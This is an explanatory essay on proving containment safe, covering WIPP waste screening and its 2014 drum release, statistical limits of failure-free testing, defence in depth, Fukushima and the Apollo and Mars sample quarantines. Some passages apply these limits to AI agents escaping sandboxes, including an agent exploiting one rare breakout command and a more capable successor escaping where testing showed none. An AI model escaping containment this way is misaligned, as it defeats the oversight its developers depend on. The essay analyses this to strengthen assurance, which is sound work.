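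No test can last that long, so the Department had to work from a list. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Scope of performance assessments* (2006) requires the Department to identify "all potential processes, events or sequences and combinations" that may affect the site, and to explain why it left any out of its calculations. Engineers call the entries features, events and processes. A pocket of pressurised brine below the mine is a feature, a drill striking the waste is an event, and the rusting of steel drums is a process.

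The U.S. Department of Energy's *Appendix SCR-2019 Feature, Event, and Process Screening for PA* (2019) describes how the Department compiled the list. The Department started with a Swedish collection based on nine earlier studies, restored entries that the Swedes had dismissed as irrelevant to their design, and added others specific to New Mexico. An EPA (1998) review refers to an initial list of 1,200 entries. The Department merged duplicates (smoking, showers and household dust all became "inhalation") and removed entries that did not apply, which left 237 for the original application. The list has had 245 entries since 2009.

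The Department may then screen out an entry for any of three reasons:

- The EPA's rules exclude it.
- It has less than one chance in 10,000 of occurring in 10,000 years.
- It would make no significant difference to releases, or would reduce them.

The Department could not calculate a meaningful probability for most of the entries it dismissed as improbable, so it relied on qualitative arguments. It assumed a probability of zero for natural events that had left no trace in the surrounding geological basin. That is reasonable for a volcano, but the one-in-10,000 threshold looks more exact than the arguments behind it. The threshold as written also applies to each event separately. If eleven independent events each fell just below it, the chance of at least one occurring could exceed one in 1,000.

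The exclusions by rule mainly concern people in the distant future. The EPA treats accidental drilling for resources as the worst human intrusion the Department must consider, and lets the Department estimate future drilling from present rates. The Department doesn't have to consider how drillers might later use a borehole to extract oil or gas. Some such rule is unavoidable because nobody can forecast the technology of the year 9000, but it makes the certificate depend on an assumption that can't be checked.

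The entries that survive go into computer models, which calculate how much radioactive material would escape in many possible futures. To add up different materials, analysts divide the quantity of each that escapes, *Qᵢ*, by its release limit, *Lᵢ*:

*R = Q₁/L₁ + Q₂/L₂ + … + Qₙ/Lₙ*

The limits depend on how much waste the site holds. For plutonium, the limit is 100 curies for every million curies of long-lived transuranic waste (waste containing elements heavier than uranium). If half the limit for plutonium and half the limit for americium escape, *R* is 1. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Containment requirements* (2006), part of 40 CFR 191, set two limits on the total over 10,000 years:

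*P(R > 1) < 1/10* and *P(R > 10) < 1/1,000*

The rule requires a "reasonable expectation" of meeting them, because proof is "not to be had in the ordinary sense of the word". The calculated probabilities cover only what the analysts put into the models. If they leave out an important event, *P* will be too low, and the omission won't be visible in the result.

The Department reviews its list before each application for recertification. In 2019 it reversed an earlier decision about radiolysis, in which radiation splits the water in brine and produces gas. Radiolysis was already on the list, but the Department had screened it out as insignificant. New analyses showed that it contributed enough gas to matter.

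### The drum that burst

On the night of 14 February 2014, an air monitor in the mine detected radioactivity. A technical team concluded that it came from a single drum, number 68660 (summarised in U.S. Department of Energy, 2015). Workers at Los Alamos National Laboratory had packed the drum with nitrate salts and a wheat-based cat litter as an absorbent. The nitrates supplied oxygen and the litter supplied fuel, so the mixture could react and heat itself, and the drum eventually burst.

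The ventilation switched automatically to filters, but some air leaked past them through two dampers (movable plates that close off a duct). The U.S. Department of Energy's *Radiological Release Event at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP)* (2015) reports that 21 workers had low levels of internal contamination and that instruments detected traces off-site.

Chemists have long known that nitrates and organic material can react dangerously. Investigators for the U.S. Department of Energy judged the accident preventable and traced it partly to the Los Alamos contractor's failure to follow its hazardous-waste permit. The people running the mine relied on procedures that were supposed to keep such a mixture out of the drums.

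The safety analysis for the mine's daily operation had become less cautious over the years, dropping 15 of 22 design-basis accidents without justifying the change. It assumed that a large release underground would never occur, so it did not count the filters and dampers as safety equipment. The dampers therefore did not have to meet the nuclear industry's ventilation code, and they leaked when the filters were needed.

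### What the certificate covered

The release did not contradict the EPA's certificate, because the certificate did not cover this phase of operation. It is a finding under subparts B and C of 40 CFR 191, which concern the site's performance in the 10,000 years after disposal. The Department of Energy itself regulated the safety of daily operations. Subpart A set separate limits on radiation from the working site, and New Mexico issued a permit for the hazardous chemicals in the waste.

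The two were not completely separate, however. One condition of the certificate required the EPA to approve each supplier's system for identifying the contents of its waste. The EPA had approved the system at Los Alamos, but drum 68660 still reached the mine. The Department had also removed errors in construction and operation from its long-term list at the outset, reasoning that procedures would ensure the work was done properly. A badly packed drum is one such error.

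The Department applied for recertification 40 days after the accident, and the EPA granted it in July 2017. According to the EPA's *Criteria for the Certification and Recertification of the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant's Compliance* (2017), under that application the Department would close filled sections of the mine, called panels, with 100 feet of loose salt instead of concrete. The Department also updated its figures for drilling, brine pockets and steel corrosion. These changes concerned the distant future and did not repair the system that had let the drum through.

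The EPA separately checked the 2014 release against the limits for a working site. Workers had resumed burying waste in January 2017, six months before the recertification, and the EPA described the restart as unrelated to its decision. It also acknowledged that the accident would lead to changes in the mine's design, including a new ventilation shaft, and that it would have to assess those changes later. It recertified the site again in 2022. According to a notice, the EPA approved two new panels in 2025 to replace space lost in three others. The next application is due by 26 November 2026, according to the EPA's *WIPP Certification and Recertification* page.

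### Why a list can't certify itself

An analyst can check that an FMEA has a line for every part on a drawing. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, similarly aims to give STPA a formal structure that helps reviewers find missing scenarios. These checks are useful, but they only compare the list with a drawing or a model. If the drawing leaves out a ground wire, the analyst can account for every part shown and still miss the failure that the wire makes possible.

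To prove that a list of failure modes is complete, an analyst would have to compare it with every way the real system could fail, and an analyst who already knew all of those would not need a method for finding them. A second method or an outside reviewer may add entries, but the longer list may still be incomplete.

Combinations make the task harder. WIPP's 245 entries form 29,890 pairs and about 2.4 million groups of three. The Department's models combine the entries it kept, but they generally leave out any entry it dismissed individually. In the laboratory cabinet, a damp filter might hold for years, and so might a dry one exposed to bursts of compressed air, but a damp filter exposed to the same bursts tears.

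An authority can reasonably certify the narrower claim that competent people searched in several ways, that they recorded what they excluded and why, and that the barrier withstands the failure modes they found. The EPA's requirement to document exclusions is valuable because a later analyst can find and correct a bad argument only if someone recorded it.

### Learning from small anomalies

A precursor is a minor event that could have become a serious failure if something else had also gone wrong. The Pensacola engine failure was a precursor to the fatal one on flight 1380. Precursors are useful because they come from the real system, including parts analysts left out of their model.

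In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio. Instruments wrongly showed that the reactor had plenty of water, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling. After about 20 minutes they realised what was happening and closed another valve. The fuel was unharmed because the reactor was running at only 9 per cent of full power. Eighteen months later, a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island. Operators made the same mistake with the reactor near full power, and part of the core melted. An engineer at the company that had designed both reactors had warned colleagues after the first event, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

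Since 1979 the NRC has run a programme that looks for such events systematically. Analysts take what went wrong as given and calculate the probability that further failures would have damaged the core. If the probability is at least one in a million, they count the event as a precursor. This helps them rank many small incidents, but the calculation depends on accident sequences that somebody has already modelled. When an event fits none of them, it is better to add the missing mechanism to the list and ask what else it could affect.

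WIPP had warning signs too. The only air monitor in service underground failed a test four days before the release, and workers put it back in use two days later. When it sounded the alarm on 14 February, the operator disabled it within about 20 minutes, because it indicated a malfunction and its recent history made a false alarm seem likely. Other equipment had been broken for months. Staff told U.S. Department of Energy investigators that people sometimes postponed tests because they feared the equipment would fail and force them to stop burying waste.

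## How much can trouble-free testing prove?

An authority can learn from precursors, in which something went slightly wrong, but often it has only a record of trials in which the barrier held every time. Statisticians can use this record to calculate an upper limit on how often the barrier fails. For a critical system, the limit is usually much weaker than the designer needs, and it depends on how the testers chose the trials.

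### The rule of three

Suppose engineers close a valve 300 times and it works every time. If the valve has the same chance *p* of failing at each attempt, and the attempts don't affect one another, the chance of 300 successes in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. A valve that fails one time in ten would almost never produce such a record, but one that fails one time in a thousand would produce it about 74 per cent of the time, so the test can't rule that rate out.

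By convention, statisticians reject any failure rate that would have made the clean record less than 5 per cent likely. The highest rate that remains after *n* clean trials satisfies

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p ≈ 3/n*

Under the rule of three, 300 clean trials let the engineers say with 95 per cent confidence that the valve fails no more than about one time in a hundred. The true failure rate may be far lower, but these trials can't establish that. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who read reports of operations with no complications.

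For a system that runs continuously, testing is measured in hours rather than trials. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a requirement that airliners have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. A system that only just met this requirement would still have about a 10 per cent chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Confirming the rate by testing alone would take three billion failure-free hours, which is about 340,000 years for one unit or 340 years for a thousand units running at once. If one failure occurred, the test would have to be nearly 60 per cent longer. Even confirming Boeing's estimate that a 787 battery cell would vent once in ten million flight hours would have taken 30 million failure-free hours.

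### Attempts to shorten the test

In 1993, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli looked for a way around this arithmetic. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, they considered a flight computer that must fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour missions. On average, one such computer would run for about 1.1 million years before its first failure. Running 10,000 of them side by side would shorten the wait to 114 years, but one failure is too few for a reliable estimate.

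Engineers can instead repair each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. In an earlier experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, one program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after one repair and on less than 0.1 per cent after six. Butler and Finelli extended the trend for this program and five others to the point where each would meet the target. Even if the trend held that far, just waiting for the last bug that needed repair to appear would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

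Successive repairs improve reliability less and less because common bugs tend to appear first, leaving rarer ones that take longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the computer take a majority vote. If each version fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether versions do fail independently by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Some inputs are hard for every programmer, so separate teams tend to make mistakes on the same inputs.

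Testing can't easily expose this dependence when failures are very rare. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in ten million hours. A test lasting a hundred years would probably show no joint failure. An engineer who took this as evidence of independence would calculate a failure rate more than 300 times too low.

Butler and Finelli found one partial exception. If a system receives only one input a day, and testing each input takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. They thought this optimistic, because slow systems usually take longer to process each input. Faster testing could still help with protective systems that act only on rare demands. A 1991 British draft guide for nuclear plants, cited by Littlewood and Strigini, did not allow designers to assume that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands.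 By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would require about 30,000 demands without a failure, which is feasible if each test is quick. The plant then needs other safeguards to reduce the risk further.

*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that engineers who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. This is compatible with the older results, which are that testing can support a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands but can't by itself support a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

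### What a clean record adds to belief

An authority may care less about the highest possible failure rate than about the chance that the system will keep working. To calculate that chance, Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian inference, which starts from a stated belief, called a prior, and adjusts it in the light of evidence. They first gave every failure rate equal weight. After *T* hours without failure, the chance of surviving another *t* hours is then

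*T / (T + t)*

After a thousand hours of testing without failure, a system therefore has an even chance of running another thousand hours without failure, but only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of running another million.

Littlewood and Strigini admitted that this prior was unrealistic, since engineers usually have some reason to trust their design. They therefore asked what an assessor would have to believe before the test to conclude, after a thousand hours without failure, that the system had an even chance of lasting a million. In one of their examples, the assessor had to put that chance at 46 per cent beforehand. The test raised it to 50 per cent, so nearly all the confidence came from the prior.

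A company's record with earlier products might justify a strong prior, but usually not one that is strong enough. If a method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and the assessor began with no opinion about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, that chance is about 92 per cent, leaving one chance in twelve that the next product falls short. This calculation also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones.

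### Conservative Bayesian inference

A full prior assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and few assessors hold beliefs that precise. Conservative Bayesian inference lets them state only what they can defend. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with that statement gives the least favourable answer after testing.

For example, an assessor who has inspected a program might believe there is a 90 per cent chance it has no flaw, but have no opinion on how often it would fail if it did have one. The program then handles 10,000 demands without failure. How likely is it to handle the next 10,000 without failure?

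If the flaw caused frequent failures, the test would almost certainly have exposed it, and if it caused extremely rare ones, the next 10,000 demands would probably not trigger it either. The worst case is a flaw that causes about one failure in 14,000 demands, because it could escape the test and still cause a failure in the next 10,000 demands. Even then, the program has a 97.4 per cent chance of handling all of them correctly.

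The method can also show how much an ordinary Bayesian calculation depends on the exact shape of its prior. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, considered an assessor who gives equal weight to every probability of failure. This assessor needs 4,602 clean demands to be 99 per cent sure that the software will survive the next 46. They then kept only how much of the prior's weight falls in each of three ranges. In one setting, the number of clean demands needed rose to 46,861, some 42,000 more, because the calculation could no longer rely on the other details of the prior.

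The answer is the worst case only for the belief the assessor stated and the question asked. It can also change abruptly. If the program in the example fails even once, its guaranteed chance of surviving the next 10,000 demands drops to zero, because the failure proves that the program has a flaw and the assessor said nothing about how bad a flaw might be. Salako and Muhammad defend this kind of result by arguing that the method can't supply evidence the assessor lacks.

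*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that analysts should be candid rather than deliberately cautious, because cautious bounds can backfire in later calculations. Suppose two equally good seals have clean records, one over 100 trials and the other over 1,000. The rule of three gives upper limits on their failure rates of 3 per cent and 0.3 per cent. An authority that treated these limits as estimates might replace the first seal only because it had been tested less. Similarly, *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make some unobserved side effects of drugs look more common than they are. An authority can avoid this problem by using a cautious bound to decide whether to approve a barrier, and a best estimate to decide where to spend money.

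### Estimating the kinds of failure still unseen

The rule of three applies to a failure that has never happened. Testers often see some failures and want to know whether other kinds remain. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate this while working on the German Enigma codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good later published it. The Good–Turing estimate is

*chance that the next trial shows a new kind ≈ f₁ / n*

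where *n* is the number of trials and *f₁* is the number of kinds seen exactly once. If testers have run a system 10,000 times and 12 kinds of failure have each appeared once, the estimate is 12/10,000, or 0.12 per cent.

This works because the next run is in nearly the same position as a run removed at random from the record. The removed run has a 12 in 10,000 chance of being the only example of its kind, in which case it would have looked new to someone who had seen only the other 9,999 runs.

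Ecologists use such estimates to judge how many animals belong to species they have not yet recorded. Böhme applied the idea to software in *STADS* (2018), treating testing as a search for new species. He used it mainly for fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. A species might be a route through the code that an input can trigger. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that if no error has appeared, the estimate gives an upper bound on the chance that the next input will expose one. An error would be something new, so finding one can't be more likely than finding a new species of any kind.

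This estimate helps in deciding when to stop testing, but it doesn't show what kinds of failure remain. A discovery chance of 0.12 per cent could come from one unseen kind or from thousands of extremely rare ones, and any of them could be catastrophic. The estimate can also be too low. It is zero if no kind of failure has appeared exactly once, but even if the last 5,000 runs showed nothing new, the rule of three allows a chance of up to 0.06 per cent that the next run will reveal a new kind of failure.

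### The chance that the analysis is wrong

Since testing can't establish very low failure rates, engineers calculate them. The calculation may itself contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that for very unlikely disasters the chance of such a mistake can matter more than the number the calculation produced. If *X* is the disaster and *A* means that the argument is sound, then

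*P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)*

A safety report gives only *P(X|A)*, the chance of disaster if its argument is sound. Suppose that chance is one in a billion, but the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. The total chance of disaster is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

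To show that one in a thousand is not an absurd guess, Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model of biomedical journals, which suggested that between 0.1 and 1 per cent of papers would be retracted if every journal received the scrutiny that leading ones do. They also describe a gap that Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found in a safety argument for an American particle collider after the collider had been running for five years. The argument relied partly on the Earth's survival, but nobody would be alive to observe the alternative. The example supports the claim that experts miss flaws. The corrected analysis put the risk even lower, which shows that a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion.

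Critics can reasonably object that *P(A)* is a guess. Retractions in medicine may be a poor guide to mistakes in structural engineering, and nobody has counted the safety arguments that looked equally good and proved wrong. *P(X|not A)* is even harder to estimate. If it were one in a million in the example, the total would be about two in a billion, hardly different from the reported figure. Ord and colleagues concede that accurate values are unlikely to be available, but reply that even rough ones can show that a reported figure is too low to trust.

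*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers a similar objection by pointing out that risk managers often have to extract uncertain probabilities from expert opinion, because doing nothing is also a decision. That justifies guessing but doesn't make the guess accurate. The formula is more convincing as a reason to distrust extreme numbers than as a way to replace them. No human argument is reliable enough to support disaster probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017).

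An engineer can avoid guessing *P(X|not A)* by assuming that the system fails whenever the argument does. Littlewood and Strigini describe this approach for assumptions in fault-tolerant design. In the example, it would give a risk of about one in a thousand. That estimate may be too pessimistic to be useful, but engineers can lower it with a second analysis that does not share the first one's assumptions.

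### Three assumptions behind the bounds

The rule of three and the other methods of learning from trials work only if the trials resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program's reliability is specific to a particular environment, and that engineers have no general way to convert a result from one environment to another. The same is true of hardware. A hundred more nail tests on a cool, ungrounded 787 battery would have tightened the statistical limit without showing how a hot or grounded one might behave.

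The trials also have to be independent. Suppose a developer runs an AI agent 10,000 times in a sandbox by giving it 100 tasks 100 times each. If the agent does much the same thing whenever it repeats a task, the developer has only about 100 separate trials. The limit on the breach rate is then 3 per cent instead of 0.03 per cent. Salako and Muhammad report that smaller departures from independence can also have a significant effect on conservative bounds. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) applies the conservative method to this problem, but the assessor must have some view about how strongly the tests are related.

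Finally, the system must stay the same. A steel liner corrodes, and a developer may update a sandbox every week. Even a repair can introduce a worse fault than the one it removes. After repairing a failure, testers can start counting again from zero, or they can keep the failure in the record and assume that the repair changed nothing. Littlewood and Wright, whose work Salako and Muhammad extend, showed in 1997 that the second policy is more cautious. Neither policy covers a repair that makes the system worse.

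### When an adversary chooses the next trial

All these trial-based bounds apply to a trial picked the same way as the earlier ones. They can be a fair guide to a physical load such as steam, but an adversary can look for the one input that defeats containment.

Suppose one command in ten million would let an agent out of a sandbox. Testers who try 10,000 random commands will miss it 99.9 per cent of the time. They can then use the rule of three to conclude, correctly, that fewer than 0.03 per cent of random commands cause a breach. Random testing can show that dangerous commands are rare, but an agent that finds one can still get out every time it uses it.

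Ord and colleagues mention a real flaw of this type. A widely used search routine in Java's standard library contained a bug that went unnoticed for nine years because it appeared only with very large lists. Ordinary users almost never triggered it, but anyone who knew about it could have done so deliberately by supplying a large enough list.

Conservative Bayesian inference doesn't solve this problem, because it considers the worst failure rate for random demands, and an adversary looks for the worst demand. Against an adversary, only the assessor's belief that the program has no flaw helps, since a flaw that doesn't exist can't be exploited. But clean random trials can't guarantee any increase in that belief. In the earlier example, the assessor was 90 per cent sure that the program was flawless. If a flaw would cause failures rarely enough, the test would have been clean with or without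 it, so in the worst case the assessor is still only 90 per cent sure after 10,000 demands or ten million.

The Good–Turing estimate fails for a similar reason. A 0.12 per cent chance that the next random run shows a new kind of failure does not apply to an agent that deliberately tries what the testers did not. The formula from Ord and colleagues still holds, because it is a law of probability, but an adversary changes the numbers in it. If the adversary can find and use any flaw in the safety argument, *P(X|not A)* approaches 1. In their example, the risk rises from one in a million to one in a thousand.

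Testers can make the trials more realistic by hiring people to attack the barrier. But if 30 expert teams all fail, the chance that a similar team would succeed could still be as high as about 10 per cent, by the rule of three. The rule gives no limit for a team with more skill, more time or knowledge of what the others tried.

A more capable AI agent creates the same difficulty even if it does not have escape as a goal. Suppose that getting out of a sandbox takes three steps, and an agent completes each one 1 per cent of the time. It would get out in one run in a million, so 10,000 runs would almost certainly pass without an escape. If its successor completes each step half the time, it will get out of the same sandbox in one run in eight. The earlier runs tested the sandbox only against a weaker agent. Recording partial progress would have given the testers a better warning, because the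 older agent would have completed the first step in about 100 of those 10,000 runs.

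## How can a containment be built to survive an unforeseen failure?

Designers can limit the harm an unforeseen failure would do, even if neither a list of known failure modes nor a long run of clean trials can rule one out. The usual approach is defence in depth, which puts several layers of protection between the hazard and the public so that the failure of one layer doesn't cause a release. Designers can also give each layer spare strength, provide a way to relieve pressure before anything bursts, and bring the system into use in stages.

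### Spare strength, relief and stages

Extra strength helps when an unforeseen event increases a load that the barrier already resists. Given the margins Sandia measured, a sound containment might well survive an unforeseen burst of steam, but a thicker wall would not keep a rubber seal from softening in the heat.

Pressure relief can also work without anyone foreseeing the cause. A boiler's safety valve opens at a set pressure, whatever has raised it, and lets out steam before the boiler can explode. Reactor containments can have vents for the same purpose. *Consideration of accidents beyond the design stage* (Costaz, 1997) describes how French engineers began in the late 1970s to study accidents in which a long, total loss of power slowly pushed the pressure past its design value. They estimated that the containment of a 900-megawatt reactor would stop working at about nine times atmospheric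 pressure. France later fitted its reactors with vents that filter the gas through a bed of sand, which traps most of the radioactive particles. But a vent adds another opening to the barrier, and someone usually has to decide when to use it.

Working in stages limits the harm a failure can do while operators are still learning. American operators first run a new reactor at no more than 5 per cent of full power. Low power also protected the fuel at Davis-Besse when a valve stuck open. Stages are useful if an early failure does less harm than a late one, if instruments can detect it, and if somebody has the authority and the means to stop.

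### Three barriers and a shared cause

Suppose a hazard must get through three barriers, and each fails once in 100 demands. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail together is

*(1/100)³ = 1/1,000,000*

Common-cause failures make this figure too low. The IAEA defines them as "multiple failures of components from shared root causes". ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* gives vibration, contamination, miscalibration and poor maintenance as examples of such causes.

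The beta-factor model is the simplest way to include them. It divides each barrier's chance of failure, *q*, into two parts. A share β comes from a cause that disables every barrier at once, and the rest comes from causes that affect one barrier at a time. For three barriers,

*P(all fail) ≈ βq + [(1 − β)q]³*

If *q* is 1/100 and β is 10 per cent, the first term is one in 1,000 and the second is less than one in a million. The total is about one in 1,000, a thousand times what it would be if the failures were independent.

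| Barriers | Share of failures with a common cause | Chance that all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 3 | 1% | About 1 in 9,900 |
| 3 | 10% | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 10% | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 10% | About 1 in 925 |

With β at 10 per cent, adding a fourth barrier or removing the third makes almost no difference. The designer would gain far more by making the existing barriers less alike, for example by giving them different power supplies or locations.

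The beta factor model is crude. As PTC's *Beta Factor Model* notes, it assumes that a common cause disables every component in the group, whereas a real one might disable two out of three. Engineers developed it for sets of similar parts, such as three identical pumps, and it fits a steel wall, a filter and an evacuation plan less well. Analysts usually estimate β from records of similar equipment. In the IAEA's procedure, common-cause events represent dependencies whose mechanisms the analyst has not modelled explicitly. β is therefore partly an allowance for the unforeseen, but records that include no great flood can't show how large that allowance should be.

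### One flood at Fukushima Daiichi

The Fukushima Daiichi plant, on Japan's Pacific coast, had six boiling-water reactors, five of them in Mark I containments. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the plant off from the electricity grid. The three running reactors shut down, and diesel generators started to power the cooling systems. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami flooded the ground around Units 1 to 4, which was about 10 metres above sea level.

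The water disabled most of the generators, the switchboards that distributed their power, and the pumps that carried heat to the sea. At Units 1 and 2 it also knocked out the batteries, so the operators lost their instruments and most of their controls. These protections were nominally separate, but many of them were in basements on the same low ground.

The designers had introduced some diversity among the generators. Two of them, serving Units 2 and 4, were cooled by air instead of seawater and stood above the flood, but they were useless because their switchboards were in a flooded basement. A similar generator at Unit 6 stayed dry, as did its switchboard, and it supplied power to Units 5 and 6, whose cores did not melt.

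In Units 1 to 3 the fuel overheated, and its metal cladding reacted with steam to produce hydrogen. Unit 1's containment reached about 1.7 times its design pressure without bursting. Investigators think that hot gas escaped past the seals of the containment's bolted lid and through pipe and cable passages. This fits the earlier warning from American experts that a very hot Mark I could fail at a much lower pressure than a cold one. Operators kept the Mark I filled with nitrogen so that hydrogen could not burn inside it, but the leaking hydrogen collected in the air of the surrounding buildings, and three of those buildings exploded.

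The building around Unit 2 at Fukushima Daiichi did not explode. A panel in its wall had come open, probably because of the explosion next door, and let the hydrogen out. The Science Council of Japan (2017) investigated why the unit still released so much radioactive material. The operators never managed to vent the containment through its pool of water, which would have trapped much of the material, and gas leaked directly from the containment instead.

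Claims Journal (2011) reported that owners had added vents to Mark I containments after the NRC recommended it in 1989, and that the vents at Fukushima had no filters. Their valves needed electricity and compressed air, which the flood had also cut off. Workers at Unit 1 had to go into the dark building to open a valve by hand, and the vent did not work until nearly a day after the tsunami, about an hour before the building exploded.

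The flood had been partly foreseen. In 2008 the plant's owner, TEPCO, calculated that a tsunami could exceed 15 metres, but it asked for further study and did not protect the site. According to the news agency NucNet, the IAEA later found that people in Japan widely assumed an accident on this scale was "simply unthinkable", and that regulators did not challenge this assumption. A dry generator and switchboard on higher ground would have helped even if no one believed the calculation, because they would have worked regardless of what had disabled the others.

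### What regulators required afterwards

According to the *IAEA Fukushima Report*, a summary by the British pro-nuclear group SONE, the IAEA recommended that layers of protection be independent and diverse enough that no single hazard could challenge them all. Regulators put this recommendation into practice through equipment.

In March 2012 the NRC ordered American plants to prepare for events beyond the design basis. Owners bought portable pumps and generators, stored them where an external event was unlikely to destroy them all, and arranged for more to arrive from two national depots. The NRC made these arrangements a permanent rule in 2019. It also required the owners of Mark I plants, and of the related Mark II, to install vents that operators could use without normal power. In 2013 it required that the vents also work in the heat, radiation and hydrogen from a melted core. NRC staff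 had also recommended filters, but the commissioners did not require them. The agency later decided that no further rules on hydrogen were necessary.

From 2013, Japan's new nuclear regulator required boiling-water reactors to have filtered vents, measures against hydrogen explosions in the buildings around the containment, and backup power and water for severe accidents.

The portable equipment is probably the best of these responses, because a pump on a lorry can help in many accidents whose causes nobody predicted. But a crew needs time to connect it, and the disaster that caused the accident may also have blocked the road. The vents deal with a narrower problem, pressure that builds up slowly, and would be too slow to help in a detonation.

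### The Apollo quarantine

Unlike the engineers at Fukushima, who at least knew what they were trying to contain, a designer who must contain an unknown organism doesn't know what it can pass through, what kills it, or how little of it would do harm.

NASA faced this problem in the 1960s. Few scientists expected to find life on the Moon, but some warned that any lunar microbes could be disastrous. *Moon Rocks and Moon Germs* (Carter, 2001) describes the quarantine that followed. On the way home, the astronauts would vacuum up lunar dust while filters cleaned the cabin air. After splashdown they would put on isolation suits, fly by helicopter to a ship and enter a sealed trailer, which would take them to the new Lunar Receiving Laboratory in Houston. They would stay in isolation until 21 days after their first exposure to lunar dust. Technicians would handle the rocks through gloves in sealed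 cabinets and test them for harmful organisms.

The plan's most obvious gap was the recovery at sea. Health officials wanted the ship to lift the capsule aboard unopened, with filters on its vents. NASA replied that the capsule was too heavy to lift safely with the crew inside and that filters would make it dangerously hot and stuffy. The interagency committee overseeing the quarantine conceded both points. One of its members, Wolf Vishniac, objected that opening the capsule in the ocean made the rest of the programme pointless.

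The laboratory also performed badly in rehearsals. In March 1969 none of its sections completed its work without a break in containment. One NASA official suggested testing the building with Q fever, an infection that incapacitates people for several days, but managers refused to risk infecting Houston. No one tested the laboratory with a live organism or inspected it again to confirm that NASA had made the changes the committee wanted. Instead, the people in charge of each area signed a certificate that it was ready. The last of them signed less than 24 hours before Apollo 11 splashed down on 24 July.

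The capsule vented its air on the way down, according to IFLScience, and opened at sea as planned. When the astronauts took off their suits, there was salt water inside, which suggests that the suits leaked. In Houston, two breaks in containment put six laboratory workers into quarantine. Carter still thinks the laboratory worked well, though he leaves open whether it could have contained a dangerous organism. Degroot (2023) concludes that the breaches across the programme would probably have exposed the Earth's biosphere to lunar microbes if any had existed. Degroot's view is more convincing for the recovery, because everyone agrees that the hatch opened before the crew reached any sealed building.

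The Apollo quarantine had stages and inspections, but the inspectors could not stop the mission. Under a 1967 agreement, the health and environmental agencies could take no action affecting the lunar programme without the unanimous agreement of a committee that included NASA. Vishniac wrote that Apollo was "moving at a pace which we can not stop".

### Containing samples from Mars

COSPAR, an international committee on space research, sets the guidelines for bringing Martian rock to Earth. They require a sealed container and a break in the "chain of contact", so that nothing that has touched Mars returns to Earth uncontained. The European Science Foundation's *Mars Sample Return backward contamination* (2012) describes three points at which the mission needs approval to continue: before launch from Earth, before departure from Mars, and before the spacecraft commits to entering Earth's atmosphere.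 Until that last commitment, controllers could still steer the spacecraft away.

On the ground, scientists would have to keep the samples in a laboratory built for the most dangerous pathogens. The laboratory must also protect the rock from terrestrial microbes, which could look like Martian life. These aims conflict. A clean room is normally kept at a higher pressure than its surroundings so that air flows out, but a containment laboratory, like the powder cabinet described earlier, is kept at a lower pressure so that air flows in. One solution is a double-walled cabinet with the lowest pressure in the gap between the walls. If either wall leaks, air flows into the gap and through its filters.

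A vent would make no sense for Martian samples, because no release of a living organism is known to be small enough to be safe. A designer can't set a safety margin either. The European Science Foundation's study group pointed out that a margin has to start from a level of exposure at which no harm has been observed or predicted, and nobody knows such a level for a Martian organism. Starting with a small sample doesn't help much, because even the first one might contain enough organisms to multiply.

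### Where "one in a million" came from

The group therefore set a limit on particles, so that engineers could design the container without knowing whether anything in it was alive. The chance of releasing a single unsterilised particle 0.01 micrometres or more across must be less than one in a million. The earlier size threshold was 0.2 micrometres, based on the smallest free-living cells. Biologists had since found smaller cells, and the group also wanted to cover viruses and virus-like particles that carry genes between microbes. The current European standard applies the limit to the first 100 years after launch from Mars.

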